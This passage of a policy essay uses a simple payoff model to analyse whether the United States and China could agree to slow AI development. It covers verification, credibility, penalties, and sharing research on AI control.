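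If China fears being left behind, American racing causes the behaviour that American hawks want to guard against. Washington sees China racing, concludes that China wants the lead, and races harder. China's estimate of p then falls further, and both countries end up racing, which China, at least, considers much worse than slowing together. A credible offer of restraint could prevent this, but Washington would have to want a joint slowdown too. Trump sounds as though he would rather race alone, and Beijing would be right to doubt a promise from him.

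If China sets its pace of AI development without regard to America's, an offer to slow down together won't change that pace. Washington should then set its own pace by weighing the risks and benefits at home and looking at how fast China is moving. America could slow down without being overtaken if China were moving slowly for its own reasons, but not if China were at full speed. In that case, only pressure or a change in its domestic needs would slow China down.

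### What verification and restraint could change

If China fears being left behind, verification that each side has kept its promises would help in two ways. America would be less likely to cheat if it expected to be caught, so p would rise. China would also lose less if America cheated anyway, because it would find out early and could start racing again. Suppose that early warning raises China's payoff for slowing alone from 1 to 1.8. Slowing is then worth 1.8 + 2.2p, and racing is still worth 2 + p. China should slow if 1.2p > 0.2, so p only has to be above one-sixth instead of one-half. Good inspections could therefore persuade China to slow even if it still thought America would probably cheat.

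The belief in decisive advantage has the opposite effect. If Chinese leaders came to think that whoever got superintelligence first would rule the world, slowing alone might be worth −7 to them instead of 1. Slowing would then be worth 11p − 7, and p would have to exceed 0.9 for slowing to be the better choice. When American politicians say that the winner will take everything, they therefore make a slowdown harder, both by giving China reason to think that America will race and by telling it that being left behind would be a disaster. Tighter chip controls, which Amodei attached to his September proposal, would also make slowing alone more dangerous for China, because catching up would be harder if America went back on its word.

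Beijing would believe in American restraint only if it involved a sacrifice or were hard to reverse. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI safety reporting as one of his first acts in office, and Washington has blocked, allowed and restricted chip sales to China within two years, so Chinese officials have little reason to rely on an executive order. A law would be harder to undo. The slowdowns that Anthropic and OpenAI say they made in 2026 involved a sacrifice, according to Altman, but Beijing had no way to check them. The next such slowdown would be more credible to Beijing if the outside evaluators whom both companies have promised to admit could share some findings with Chinese counterparts.

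Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish checking compliance with an agreement from enforcing it. Inspectors can tell each government what the other is doing, but only a penalty, such as economic sanctions, makes cheating less attractive. If China fears being left behind, it might need little more than information to comply, but if either country wants the lead, it would also need to face a penalty for cheating. Since neither government can be sure what the other wants, both would probably insist on penalties in the agreement.

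Sharing research on how to keep AI under control would be a worthwhile first step for Washington, whatever China's motives are. Rendall and colleagues recommend it because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the research would also signal that America wanted to avoid a race, but only weakly, because America could share it and keep racing.

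A verified slowdown would be harder to maintain than a limit on missiles. Inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect superintelligence to eventually be possible on widely available hardware. A limit on computing power that reassured Beijing in the first year could be too loose by the fifth, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it and persuade each other each time.
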